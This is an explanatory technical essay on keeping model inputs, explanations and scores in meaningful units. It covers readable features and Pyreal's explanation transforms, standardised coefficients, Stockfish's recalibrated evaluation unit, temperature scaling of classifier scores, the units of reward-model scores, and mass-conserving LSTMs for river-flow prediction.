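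Meaningful features are the hardest to supply, because rewording a feature doesn't make it meaningful. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth lowered a child's risk score and could not see why that would protect a child. The feature was understandable, and it may have been predictive because of some quirk in how the county records cases, but the screener had no reason to rely on it.

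Readers in the five projects wanted different kinds of information. Six clinicians, with 17.5 years of experience on average, used models to predict complications after heart surgery. Zewe (2022) reports in *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models* that they wanted the original recordings behind summary features such as mean heart rate, so they could look for anomalies. By contrast, learning scientists who studied online courses found "participation" more useful than a count of forum posts. Security analysts had to investigate the internet domains that a suspect computer had contacted, so they needed the relevant log entries more than a count of failed requests. Satellite operators asked to see which values were real measurements and which the software had filled in for missing data.

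Which form is useful depends on what the reader will do with it. A reader checking a particular event needs a way to find the original record, while one comparing many students needs a summary. Developers may want the model-ready form, because scaling errors are visible only there. An activation that no one will act on or check can stay in whatever units training produced.

These properties do not guarantee a legible variable. A feature can be readable, human-worded and understandable while its values are wrong, although trackability and simulatability let a reader detect the errors. The taxonomy also has no separate property for the zero point, which matters a good deal in explanations.

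### What readable inputs cost in accuracy

A builder can make explanations readable by training the model on readable features, or by leaving the model alone and translating its explanations. Only the first can reduce the model's accuracy. Zytek told Zewe that the team had retrained the child-welfare model using only features that met its definitions of interpretability, and that "the performance decrease was almost negligible".

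Neither the article nor the taxonomy paper supports this claim with figures for the accuracy before and after, or for the number of features that were kept. The paper in fact warns that restricting a model to features people find meaningful may reduce its performance, because the model can then no longer pick up patterns that nobody expected.

The claim is still plausible for this model. Many of its features had weights at or near zero, and others repeated the same information, as the age groups repeated age, so removing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose accuracy depends on hundreds of small, obscure signals. A builder can find out how much accuracy is lost only by training the model with and without the features and comparing the two versions on the same held-out cases.

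### Translating an explanation

The second option needs software that keeps track of every change to the data. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pyreal*, built such a system for tabular data. It distinguishes four *feature spaces*, or forms that the same data can take, which they illustrate with the location of a block of houses:

- original: latitude 37.7, longitude −122.5
- model-ready: "neighbourhood is Oceanview: true"
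- algorithm-ready, the form the explanation method expects: "neighbourhood: Oceanview"
- interpretable: "neighbourhood: Oceanview (San Francisco)"

The algorithm-ready form exists because some explanation methods shuffle the values of one feature at a time to see how the predictions change. Models that accept only numbers usually receive a category as *one-hot* columns, one true-or-false column for each possible value. Shuffling one of these columns alone can put a block in two neighbourhoods at once, or in none. Shuffling the whole category avoids this.

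In Pyreal, the developer marks whether each transform is required for the model, the explanation method or the reader. Pyreal first converts the original data to the form the explanation method requires and runs the method, converting the data further to the form the model requires whenever the method requires a prediction. It then undoes the transforms that made the explanation harder to read and applies any that make it easier to read. Finally, it converts the input so that the reader sees a value and its effect in the same terms.

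How to undo a transform depends on the kind of explanation. Additive methods such as SHAP give each feature a contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Other methods show examples, such as similar houses from the training data.

| Transform | Undoing it in additive contributions | Undoing it in an example |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Add up the contributions of the category's columns | Turn the columns back into the category |
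| Standardisation of an input | Nothing to change | Apply the stored mean and standard deviation |
| Removal of a feature | Give it a contribution of zero | Show "any" |
| Grouping numbers into ranges | Use the contribution of the range that contains the number | Show the range and its limits |
| Merging categories | Use the contribution of the merged category | Show the merged category and its members |

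Suppose a house has a heat pump, and its three heating columns contribute 9,000 euros for "heat pump: true", 2,000 for "gas: false" and 1,000 for "oil: false" to the predicted price. The reader should see "heating: heat pump, +12,000 euros". Summing the columns is valid because these contributions are additive. Importance scores obtained by shuffling each column separately can't be combined this way, so the whole category has to be shuffled together and its importance measured again. When the size of a category's contribution is averaged over many houses, the columns should be summed for each house before taking absolute values. If two columns contribute 9,000 and −3,000 euros to one price, the category contributes 6,000 euros, but taking absolute values first gives 12,000.

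Even for SHAP, the sum of the columns' contributions may differ from the contribution the category would get as a single feature. The two agree in a linear model. In a model with interactions, treating the columns separately may have led SHAP to evaluate impossible houses, with both gas and oil or with neither. Zytek and colleagues leave to future work a formal check of how faithful translated explanations are to the model.

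Some transforms, such as those that aggregate many measurements into one feature, have no useful inverse for contributions. When an inverse is missing, Pyreal either skips that step or stops translating, depending on what later steps require. Principal component analysis replaces correlated inputs with weighted sums of them, and whether a component's contribution can be split between the inputs depends on the model. For standardised rooms *r* and floor area *a*, the components are (*r* + *a*)/√2 and (*r* − *a*)/√2. Anyone who has both components can recover *r* and *a* exactly, and in a linear model each component's contribution also splits into a part for rooms and a part for area. But if the model squares the first component, the result contains the product *r* × *a*, and nothing in the model assigns that product to one input or the other. The taxonomy paper counts principal components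 as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the inputs behind them.

Hashing loses information. A model builder who has 10,000 street names may use a fixed formula to assign each to one of 1,000 columns, so that about ten streets share a column. The column alone is then not enough to identify a house's street. The raw record can supply the name, but the model treats all ten streets alike, so the contribution belongs to the group. Labelling it "Station Road: +8,000 euros" would wrongly imply that the model had estimated a separate effect for that street.

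For both transforms, it is better to treat the transform as the first step of the model and run the explanation method on the untransformed data. The method then assigns contributions directly to rooms and floor area, though how it divides the effects they share still depends on its own rules. It can't distinguish streets that hashing has merged.

Translating an explanation can also hide important information. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a developer whose model uses race to predict reoffending, and who groups race with other features under the label "socioeconomic factors". If race contributed 0.30 to a risk score and employment contributed −0.25, the reader would see only a small combined contribution of 0.05. A short list may suit screeners in a hurry, but an auditor needs the untranslated contributions, so the builder should keep them.

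### An age of 1.5

Suppose that the house-price model also uses the age of the building, with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 20. For one house, the explanation lists a standardised age of 1.5 and a contribution of −0.12. As before, the builder has also standardised the price, with a mean of 300,000 euros and a standard deviation of 100,000. The translation is

age = 40 + 1.5 × 20 = 70 years

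contribution = −0.12 × 100,000 = −12,000 euros

The reader then sees "Age 70 years: 12,000 euros less than the average estimate".

Converting the age requires both the mean and the standard deviation, because an age is a position on a scale. The contribution is a difference between two prices, so the means cancel. Adding the mean price of 300,000 would turn a deduction of 12,000 into a price of 288,000. The standard deviation of age isn't used to convert the contribution, so Pyreal leaves contributions unchanged when it undoes the scaling of an input. Undoing the scaling of the output is a separate step, which is easy to forget because the numbers look reasonable without it.

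If the model is linear, the weight provides a simple check. A standardised weight of −0.08 gives the contribution, −0.08 × 1.5 = −0.12, and converts to −400 euros per year of age. The house is 30 years older than average, and 30 × −400 gives the same −12,000 euros as before. In a nonlinear model, dividing the contribution by 30 would not give the effect of one more year.

If the model predicts the logarithm of price, a contribution of −0.12 lowers the predicted price by about 11 per cent, and the amount in euros depends on the estimate it is applied to. It takes about 34,000 euros off the average estimate of 300,000 euros, but about 41,000 if another feature has already contributed +0.20. It is therefore safer to print the contribution as a percentage than in euros.

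A contribution is measured relative to a comparison group. If a builder used the same linear model to compare the same house with a new suburb where the average age is 10 years, age would account for −24,000 euros instead of −12,000. This can mislead badly in less familiar settings. MIT's *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes how an explanation may show three past referrals for abuse as lowering a child's risk score, because it compares the child with the averages in a database of reported cases. Labeling the contribution "fewer referrals than the average reported child" prevents the reader from concluding that referrals protect children.

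### Comparing inputs that have different units

The house-price model adds 40,000 euros per room and subtracts 20 euros per metre. A reader can't tell which input matters more by comparing these coefficients, because the size of each depends on the unit of its input.

Standardised coefficients express every effect per standard deviation of the input. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007 draft; published 2008) recommended dividing by two standard deviations by default. The coefficient is then the predicted difference between a house one standard deviation below the mean and a house one standard deviation above it. This makes numeric inputs comparable with unscaled yes-or-no inputs. If half the houses have a garden, the garden variable has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the step from no to yes also covers two standard deviations.

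Suppose a garden adds 50,000 euros. It appears to matter most when the other effects are given per single standard deviation, with rooms at 48,000 euros and distance at −30,000. It drops to third place when they are given per two standard deviations, at 96,000 and −60,000. A step from no to yes equals two standard deviations only if half the houses have a garden. If one house in ten has one, the step is more than three standard deviations. The R function that Gelman and Su document in *standardize* applies the two-standard-deviation rule and lets the user choose whether to rescale yes-or-no inputs as well.

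Critics object that standardised coefficients mix the effect of an input with its spread in the sample. University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* makes this case and traces it back through King and Greenland in the 1980s to Blalock in 1961. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected the practice in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations as measures of effect*. With a single input, the standardised coefficient is the correlation, and Baguley's *When correlations go bad* quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called the correlation "an artificial concept of no real utility" for many kinds of data. Not everyone agreed with the critics, and the journal *Epidemiology* printed *In Defense of Standardized Regression Coefficients* in 1991.

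The table reproduces the objection with numbers. In both places, each extra metre from the station lowers the price by 20 euros, and the other factors affecting price vary equally and are independent of distance.

| | Compact town | Wide region |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of distance | −20 euros per metre | −20 euros per metre |
| Standard deviation of distance | 500 metres | 3,000 metres |
| Standard deviation of price from other causes | 80,000 euros | 80,000 euros |
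| Standard deviation of price in total | about 80,600 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Effect of two standard deviations of distance | −20,000 euros | −120,000 euros |
| Fully standardised coefficient | −0.12 | −0.60 |

A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that buyers in the region care roughly five times as much about the station. The University of Notre Dame's *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* makes the same point about models with several linked equations. If two populations differ in the variance of one input, all the standardised coefficients change and the populations look completely different. Gelman's version has the same weakness, as the second-to-last row shows, but it leaves the price in euros, which makes the cause easier to spot.

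The two sides are largely answering different questions. Distance explains more of the variation in prices across the region than in the town, and the standardised coefficient reflects that. For someone estimating how a new station would affect the price of one house, the relevant figure is 20 euros per metre in both places.

Correlated inputs weaken even the comparison within one sample. If rooms and floor area have a correlation of 0.9, houses with the same floor area differ in rooms by a standard deviation of only about 0.5, so "1.2 more rooms, all else equal" describes few real houses. In 1994, Bring proposed scaling coefficients by this smaller standard deviation instead. University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* shows that this gives the same ranking as the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. The "biggest" effect is then the one most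 clearly distinguishable from zero, which may not be the one that changes the price most.

Translated attributions have the same problem, even when they are in euros. People often rank features by the average size of their contributions over all houses. In the linear model, with normally distributed distances, the average for distance is about 8,000 euros in the town and 48,000 in the region, so the builder should report the sample along with the ranking. The builder can avoid this dependence on the sample's spread by comparing changes that the reader can picture, such as one more room, which adds 40,000 euros, and one more kilometre, which subtracts 20,000.

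## Giving a score a new unit when the old one no longer holds

Converting a contribution to euros works because the model predicts a price, which has its own unit. Other models produce a score whose unit is only a convention, and a change to the model can break that convention while the score keeps its old name. Stored means and standard deviations don't help then, because there is no familiar unit to convert back to. The builder has to *calibrate* the score, which means finding out what it now corresponds to in the world and fitting a rule that converts it into something people can check, such as a probability. The chess program Stockfish is a useful example because its developers have published their rule and their reasons for it.

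### From pawns to winning chances

Stockfish chooses moves by searching ahead and assigning a number, called the evaluation, to each position it reaches. Chess engines have traditionally reported this number in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn, even if it came from better-placed pieces. When experts still wrote the evaluation function, this unit was based on a value in the code, the 208 internal points that the function gave a pawn in the endgame. Stockfish divided the evaluation by 208 before showing it, so an internal value of 416 appeared as +2.00.

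From 2020, a neural network called NNUE gradually took over the evaluation, and its training did not fix the value of an extra pawn at 208. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (VandeVondele, 2022), a developer's note on a change to the code, gives the evaluation at which Stockfish had a 50 per cent chance of beating itself. It was 1.13 pawns in June 2020, 1.15 in June 2021, 1.34 in April 2022 and 1.67 in July 2022. A user who had learned in 2021 that +1.15 meant a 50 per cent chance of winning would have overestimated the chance at that score a year later. Some of this drift may reflect better defence instead of a change in the evaluation, since it takes a larger advantage to beat a stronger defender.

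VandeVondele therefore redefined the reported number in November 2022. An evaluation of +1.00 now means a 50 per cent chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself on Fishtest, the project's testing system, with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. The engine still searches on internal values and plays the same moves, so the change affects only what users see. When the Stockfish developers announced version 15.1, they told users to expect somewhat smaller but consistent numbers from then on.

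### How the developers fit and apply the unit

The rule comes from a *win-draw-loss model*, which estimates the chance of each result from the internal value *v*. The chance of winning is

*W*(*v*) = 1 / (1 + e^((*a* − *v*)/*b*))

Here *a* is the internal value at which the chance of winning is 50 per cent, and *b* sets how fast that chance rises around that point. At *a* + *b* it is 73 per cent, and at *a* − *b* it is 27 per cent. The chance of losing is *W*(−*v*), and the remainder is the chance of a draw.

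The same internal value can be worth more at one stage of the game than at another, so *a* and *b* vary. Early versions of the model calculated them from the number of half-moves played. *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a forum discussion, explains that this number stood in for the phase of the game, which was harder to fit. Later versions use the material on the board, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, which gives 78 at the start. Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, published the version of September 2026. With *m* as the material divided by 58, it is

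*a* = −142.7*m*³ + 372.4*m*² − 340.7*m* + 415.2

*b* = 5.9*m*³ + 15.6*m*² − 30.6*m* + 69.6

Nurnberg fitted these curves to 109 million positions from 2 million games between versions of nearly equal strength. The developers quote *a* at a material count of 58 as the *normalising constant*, which is now 304. At first, Stockfish divided every internal value by such a constant, so +1.00 meant exactly 50 per cent only around move 32. The current code divides by the *a* for the material on the board:

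reported evaluation = *v* / *a*(material)

The table applies the September formulas to an internal value of 304.

| Material | *a* | *b* | Chance of winning | Reported evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 283 | 71 | 57% | +1.07 |
| 58 | 304 | 61 | 50% | +1.00 |
| 40 | 311 | 58 | 47% | +0.98 |
| 17 | 344 | 62 | 35% | +0.88 |

Dividing by 304 throughout would give +1.00 in every row, although the chance of winning ranges from 57 to 35 per cent. Varying the divisor keeps the meaning of +1.00 constant but makes the relation between the reported and internal values more complicated.

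Very large Stockfish evaluations have a different unit. According to Stockfish's documentation, 200.00 marks a winning position for the player in a database of solved endgames, and each 0.01 below that is one half-move of distance from such a position. An evaluation of 199.50 therefore means that such a position is 50 half-moves, or 25 moves, away. Anyone who averages evaluations should exclude these values first.

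### The same evaluation in engine games and human games

A 50 per cent chance of winning doesn't mean even chances, because at +1.00 the other half of the games are draws. Chess scores a win as 1 and a draw as ½, so the *expected score* is about 0.75. The table compares the model of February 2023, which Kominek (2023), in *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, tabulated at move 32, with the formula that the chess website Lichess uses for human games:

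Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

| Evaluation | Stockfish wins | Stockfish draws | Stockfish's expected score | Lichess's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.3% | 99.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| +0.50 | 5.4% | 94.6% | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| +1.00 | 49.7% | 50.3% | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| +1.50 | 94.5% | 5.5% | 97.3% | 63.5% |
| +2.00 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 67.6% |

The figure Lichess calls a chance of winning behaves like an expected score, because it has no separate term for draws and gives 50 per cent in an equal position. At +1.00, Lichess's 59 per cent should therefore be compared with Stockfish's expected score of 75 per cent. Comparing it with Stockfish's win rate of 49.7 per cent would wrongly suggest that humans convert the advantage more often. Lichess based its formula on games between players rated about 2300, who are strong amateurs or minor titleholders. They can still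 lose from +2.00, whereas Stockfish almost always wins. At +0.50 the human figure is slightly higher than Stockfish's, because a small advantage between two copies of Stockfish usually ends in a draw.

A reply in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* points out that both curves can be right for their own games. The unit "50 per cent chance of winning" is therefore incomplete unless the players and the time limit are given.

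Lichess converts centipawns to an expected score because equal differences in centipawns can have very unequal consequences. By its formula, a 300-centipawn mistake lowers the expected score from 50 to 25 per cent in an equal position, but only from 98.8 to 96.5 per cent at +12.00. Stockfish's redefinition doesn't remove this problem, since going from +0.50 to +1.00 still matters far more than going from +2.00 to +2.50.

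Three years after the change, Roberts (2025), in *Stockfish evaluation*, called the new unit confusing, found centipawns easier to think in, and considered switching to another engine. Another user in the discussion, Rowen, described the old unit as vague but simple, and had adapted to the new one by memorising that +1 means an expected score of 75 per cent and +2 nearly 100. A third, Uri Blass, replied that players don't think in centipawns anyway, and that someone who is two pawns ahead, for example, doesn't put a pawn value on the opponent's initiative.

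Roberts has a point, because anyone can see an extra pawn on the board, while few people know what to expect from games between two copies of Stockfish. But dividing by 208 again would restore only the word "pawn", since the network's values had already stopped matching what a pawn is worth. The developers could instead have measured how much removing a pawn changes the network's evaluation on average, but that average would hide large differences between positions. A winning chance is less familiar but easier to test, because anybody can count the wins. One remaining weakness is the name "centipawns", which Stockfish still uses although the unit is no longer a hundredth of a pawn.

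### Confidence scores and reward models

A classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, needs a similar correction. Suppose one predicts whether a house will sell within a month and gives "yes" a raw score (a logit) of 3 and "no" a score of 0. The usual conversion, softmax, exponentiates both scores and divides each result by the sum of the two results, which gives 95 per cent for "yes". We can read this number as a probability only if sales records show that about 95 of every 100 such houses sell within a month.

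Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many neural networks were overconfident, and that *temperature scaling* often corrected most of the error. The builder divides all raw scores by one positive number, the temperature *T*, chosen to make the known outcomes of held-out cases as probable as possible. With *T* = 2, the score of 3 becomes 1.5 and the probability falls to 82 per cent. The highest score stays the highest, so the classifier's decisions do not change.

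Like *b* in the chess model, the temperature sets how quickly the probability changes with the score. A single temperature, like a single smearing factor for log prices, can't suit groups that need different corrections. The builder may have to fit one for each group, as Stockfish needs an *a* and a *b* for each amount of material.

A model trained to output probabilities directly may still need calibration. The chess engine Lc0 has predicted wins, draws and losses since 2019. Lc0 (2023) describes repeated work to make these predictions more realistic, including a correction for blunders deliberately induced in the training games. Version 0.30 added a further rescaling of the output.

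Scores can also describe preferences, as in a *reward model*, which developers use to train language models. It scores answers to a question so that better-liked answers get higher scores. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between two answers, with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the answers have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the chance that people prefer A is

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

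If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. If the first scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Only differences matter, so scores of 3 and 2 make the same prediction as 103 and 102. People usually compare answers to the same question, so training also doesn't determine what constant to add to all the scores for each question. So a score of 3 for an answer about cooking and 1 for an answer about tax law don't show that the cooking answer is better.

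Chess ratings have the same property. Stockfish's documentation notes that a match determines only the difference between two players' Elo ratings, and that ratings from groups with different reference players aren't comparable. A difference of 1 in the formula above corresponds to about 174 points in the standard Elo formula.

A builder can supply a zero point by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same question. A result of 1 then means that people should prefer the new answer to the reference 73 per cent of the time. This figure applies to people like those who made the training choices. If the model exaggerates differences, the builder may need to divide the result by a temperature first. Some training programs standardise rewards before using them, so the reader must convert a difference back to the original scale before applying the formula.

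### Checking the unit and noticing when it goes stale

A *reliability check* tests units of this kind on cases that were not used in the fitting. The builder groups these cases by score and compares the average predicted chance in each group with the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. For Stockfish, one could take one position evaluated near +1.00 from each of 1,000 new games. About 500 should end in wins, and chance alone would rarely move the count outside 468 to 532. For a reward model, one could collect new pairs of answers whose scores differ by about 1 and ask people which answer in each pair they prefer.

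Taking one position per game matters because all positions in a game share its result. Nurnberg's 109 million positions contain only about 2 million independent results. The games should also come from the players the reader cares about. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* examined the Lichess formula using about 4,500 recent games. It kept those with a player rated above 2500 and a rating gap of less than 50 points, so that a difference in skill wouldn't be mistaken for the effect of the position.

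The builder should repeat the check at several scores and within groups such as endgames, because passing it overall isn't enough. About 24 per cent of the positions in Nurnberg's data led to wins, so a model that gave every position a 24 per cent chance would pass overall without distinguishing strong positions from weak ones. Errors can also cancel out between groups, as they would if Stockfish divided by 304 at every stage of the game.

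The definition fixes the chance of winning only at +1.00, so checking only that score would miss changes at others. At +0.50, the chance of winning was 5.4 per cent in the model that Kominek tabulated. It is about 6.5 per cent with the constants in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and 7.5 per cent with Nurnberg's latest constants.

Such a unit becomes outdated most obviously when the model changes. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221120-0859*, set the normalising constant to 361 two weeks after the redefinition. In early 2024, a change to the network raised the internal values, and the constant rose from 328 to 345 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024). That update also fixed an error that had shifted the model by eight moves. By January 2026 the constant had reached 385 (Nurnberg, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026). In September it dropped to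 304. Under the new fit, a position that the previous version evaluated at +1.00 had about a 79 per cent chance of winning instead of 50, so a check on 1,000 games would easily have exposed the error.

The constant can also change because the developers select different games. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* describes an update in which the constant rose from 329 to 368. The same update excluded more positions with little material and admitted only games between versions of similar strength, so some of the rise may come from the selection. Anyone who archives evaluations should store the program's version with them, because the meaning of +1.00 may change from one year to the next.

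Formulas that other people build on the score can also become outdated. A score of 167 centipawns in July 2022 became 100 under the redefinition. Lichess's formula gives 65 per cent for the old number and 59 for the new one, so a website that kept the formula would have lowered its estimate for a position that hadn't changed.

Training a language model to get high scores from a reward model can make the score's unit inaccurate. The language model's answers gradually become unlike those that people compared when the reward model was fitted. For example, it may learn to write longer answers because the reward model overvalues length. A score difference of 1 may then no longer mean that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time, even though the reward model hasn't changed. To check this, people have to compare the language model's latest answers, since the original pairs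 would still give the old result.

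## Internal variables that stay in physical units during training

Calibration gives a unit to a model's final score after training, but it does not change the variables between input and output. A builder can sometimes fix the units of those variables in advance by restricting what the model may do with them. Hydrologists have trained restricted and unrestricted versions of the same kind of network to predict flow in the same rivers, and comparing the two shows what is lost by restricting the model.

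The task is to predict a river's daily flow from the weather in its basin, the area that drains into it. Hydrologists often express rain and flow in millimetres. A flow of 10 cubic metres per second from a basin of 864 square kilometres equals 1 millimetre of water a day over the whole basin. Rain, stored water and flow then share a unit, so anyone can add and subtract them.

### From memory cells to water stores

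A common network for this task is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads the weather one day at a time and carries numbers called memory cells from each day to the next. In the original version,

cell today = cell yesterday + *f*(today's inputs, yesterday's output)

where *f* is a learned function. Learned *gates*, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much enters a cell and how much of it reaches the output. Builders normally standardise all the inputs, and nothing ties a cell's value to an amount of water. Hydrologists have found cells that rise and fall with the snowpack, but a value of 0.7 in such a cell has no unit.

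Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned the cells into stores of water. Their mass-conserving LSTM treats rain separately from the other inputs, such as temperature, which only influence the gates. Let *x* be the day's rain in millimetres and **c** the list of amounts in the cells. Each day the network computes

**m** = *R***c** + **i***x*

**c**_new = (1 − **o**) ⊙ **m**

**h** = **o** ⊙ **m**

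where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The input gate **i** splits the rain between the cells, and its entries add up to 1. The matrix *R* moves water from cell to cell. Each of its columns says where one cell's water goes, and also adds up to 1. The output gate **o** sets the fraction of each cell's water that leaves. The rest stays in **c**_new, and **h** is the outflow.

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 millimetres of water, and 8 millimetres of rain arrive. The input gate splits the rain 0.75 to 0.25, and no water moves between the cells, so they then hold 36 and 12 millimetres. With output gates of 0.1 and 0.5, they release 3.6 and 6 millimetres, a total of 9.6. They keep 32.4 and 6 millimetres, a total of 38.4. The 40 millimetres held at the start plus the 8 of rain equal the 9.6 released plus the 38.4 kept.

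The gates themselves read something else:

**i** = softmax(*W***a** + *U***c**/‖**c**‖ + **b**)

The output gate has the same form, with its own weights and a logistic function instead of softmax. Here **a** contains the other inputs, and ‖**c**‖ is the total water in the cells, so **c**/‖**c**‖ gives each cell's share. In the example, the gates receive 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 30 and 10. Using shares prevents large inputs from pushing the logistic function onto its flat ends, where training hardly changes it. The model therefore keeps each store in millimetres for the water account and a scaled copy for the gates.

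Conservation also prevents the rescaling that ordinary networks allow. Multiplying one cell by 10 would require a column of *R* that no longer adds up to 1, so every cell has to be in the same unit as the rain. Hoedt and colleagues prove that the stored water always equals the initial amount plus all the rain minus all the outflow. This holds for any weights, including the random ones before training, so conserving water is not evidence that the model has learned anything about rivers.

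### What conservation costs in 447 basins

Hoedt and colleagues trained ten mass-conserving networks on ten years of data from 447 basins in the United States and averaged their predictions. They scored the averaged predictions by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The median score over the basins was 0.744, compared with 0.763 for an ensemble of ordinary LSTMs and 0.676 for the best conventional hydrological model in the comparison.

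The conserving network underestimated the highest 2 per cent of flows, which matter most for flood warnings, by a median of 14.7 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for the LSTM. The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much to a flood forecaster. The conserving network can be slower to run, because when *R* changes from day to day, the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of cells, compared with the square for an LSTM.

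In five randomly chosen basins, Hoedt and colleagues removed conservation from one part of the network at a time. Accuracy fell each time, and it fell most when *R* could create or destroy water. The accuracy gap to the LSTM may therefore come from other differences between the two designs as well as from conservation.

If all the rain and all the stores double while the other inputs stay the same, the shares in the scaled copy don't change, so the gates don't either, and the outflow exactly doubles. An arithmetic test by Hoedt and colleagues shows that this property is also useful outside hydrology. They trained networks to add two marked numbers in a list, all between 0 and 0.5, and then tested them on numbers up to 5. Making the numbers ten times larger should multiply the squared error of a network with this property by 100, from 0.004 to 0.4. They measured 0.8 ± 0.5 for such a network,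 while the ordinary LSTM's error rose from 0.008 to 21.4.

The same property can be a disadvantage in a river basin, since wet ground may release a larger fraction of new rain than dry ground. The gates receive only the distribution of water among the cells, which doesn't directly indicate how wet the basin is. Training can partly compensate for this by letting the distribution change as the basin fills.

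The cells also picked up information about snow, which the training data did not include. In one basin, the sum of four cells followed the water content of the snowpack as estimated by Snow-17, an established snow model. The correlation was at least 0.91 according to the paper's text and at least 0.8 according to the figure's caption. Checking whether the cells are in millimetres requires comparing the amounts themselves, because cells that held exactly half the snow would still correlate perfectly with it.

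### When the rain gauges miss water

Strict conservation assumes that gauges record all the water entering the basin, but wind can blow snow past a gauge, and groundwater can arrive from a neighbouring basin. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an incomplete water account restricts a model to physically wrong solutions and makes it less accurate than an unrestricted LSTM. The paper cites several earlier studies for this loss of accuracy, including Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) on strictly enforced conservation.

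Suppose 650 millimetres of rain and snow fall in a year, but the gauges record only 500. The river carries away 400 and the other 250 evaporate. A model that strictly conserves water and predicts the river flow correctly has only 100 millimetres left for evaporation, which is 150 too few. This error is easy to miss because the flow prediction is right and nobody measures the evaporation. If the river carried 520 millimetres a year, the strict model would have to underpredict the flow in the long run, because it can discard water but can't create any. An ordinary LSTM doesn't have to conserve water, so it can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain and snow could supply.

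Several of the same researchers answered the objection in 2025 with *relaxed* conservation. An extra gate *g*, which can be positive or negative, removes water from a store or adds some:

**c**_new = (1 − **o** − **g**) ⊙ **m**

The first cell in the example holds 36 millimetres and has an output gate of 0.1. If *g* is −0.05, the cell still releases 3.6 millimetres but keeps 34.2, which together is 1.8 millimetres more than it held. The designers limit *g* so that the store can't become negative and the added water can at most replace what the cell has just released.

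The water balance now holds only with the extra term included, and training can adjust that term to offset any error, including ones unrelated to the gauges. But the term is in millimetres and dated, so a reader can check when the model adds water and consider where it could have come from.

### Strict and relaxed stores on a map

Wang and colleagues tested both versions in PECAN, a model that gives each square of a four-kilometre grid its own fast store and slow store. The grid covers the headwaters of the North Platte River in Colorado, a 3,688-square-kilometre basin where much of the year's precipitation falls as snow. Precipitation enters the model in physical units, but temperatures are normalised because they serve only as inputs to the gates. Part of the fast store's outflow, the *trash cell* flux, represents water that never reaches the river, for instance because it evaporates. A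 fixed calculation routes the rest downstream.

For comparison, they trained networks that use basin-wide averages, some on this basin alone and others on 532 basins together. The table gives the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency at the basin's outlet for the test years, October 2012 to September 2022.

| Training | Ordinary LSTM | Strict conservation | Relaxed conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This basin, averaged inputs | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
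| 532 basins, averaged inputs | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| This basin, gridded inputs (PECAN) | – | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Strict conservation lowered the networks' score by 0.05 when they were trained on one basin and raised it by 0.04 when they were trained on 532. Relaxed conservation lowered the score by 0.16 with one basin and raised it by 0.09 with 532. VIC, a conventional physical model that the researchers calibrated for this basin, scored 0.78.

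More training data may explain the change of sign, but the networks trained on 532 basins were also given 27 facts about each basin, such as its geology, and 365 days of weather before each prediction. The locally trained LSTM was given 180 days of weather, and the two conserving networks only 60. The ranking also changes with the measure used. The LSTM trained on 532 basins overestimated the total flow by 30 per cent, while the one trained locally underestimated it by 8 per cent. All these scores come from a single outlet, so they show that conservation can help or hurt, but not which it usually does.

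PECAN's equations, as Wang and colleagues print them, also leave a gap in the water balance. Every day the slow store gains a fraction of what the fast store holds, but no equation subtracts that water from the fast store. If the fast store holds 30 millimetres and the fraction is 0.02, the slow store gains 0.6 millimetres while the fast store still holds 30. Unless the program differs from the printed equations, even the strict version creates water. A builder can catch this kind of error by adding up all the model's stores and flows over a few simulated days, which takes minutes when everything is in millimetres.

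### Snow that left in winter

In the North Platte basin, the snowpack grows until about April and feeds the river mainly in May and June, so a correct model would store the winter's snow for months. To find out whether PECAN did, Wang and colleagues compared its stores and flows with independent estimates of precipitation, snow, soil moisture and evaporation.

The stores followed soil moisture well over time, with correlations of up to 0.8, but matched its spatial pattern less well. They followed the snowpack only weakly. PECAN was removing part of the winter's snow from the basin as losses through the trash cell. The cell's flux began to rise in November, peaked around February and almost disappeared in summer, whereas evaporation should be small in winter and large in summer. The flux was largest along the high ridges, where snow collects and where VIC estimated the least winter evaporation.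 Its monthly values had a correlation of more than 0.9 with precipitation.

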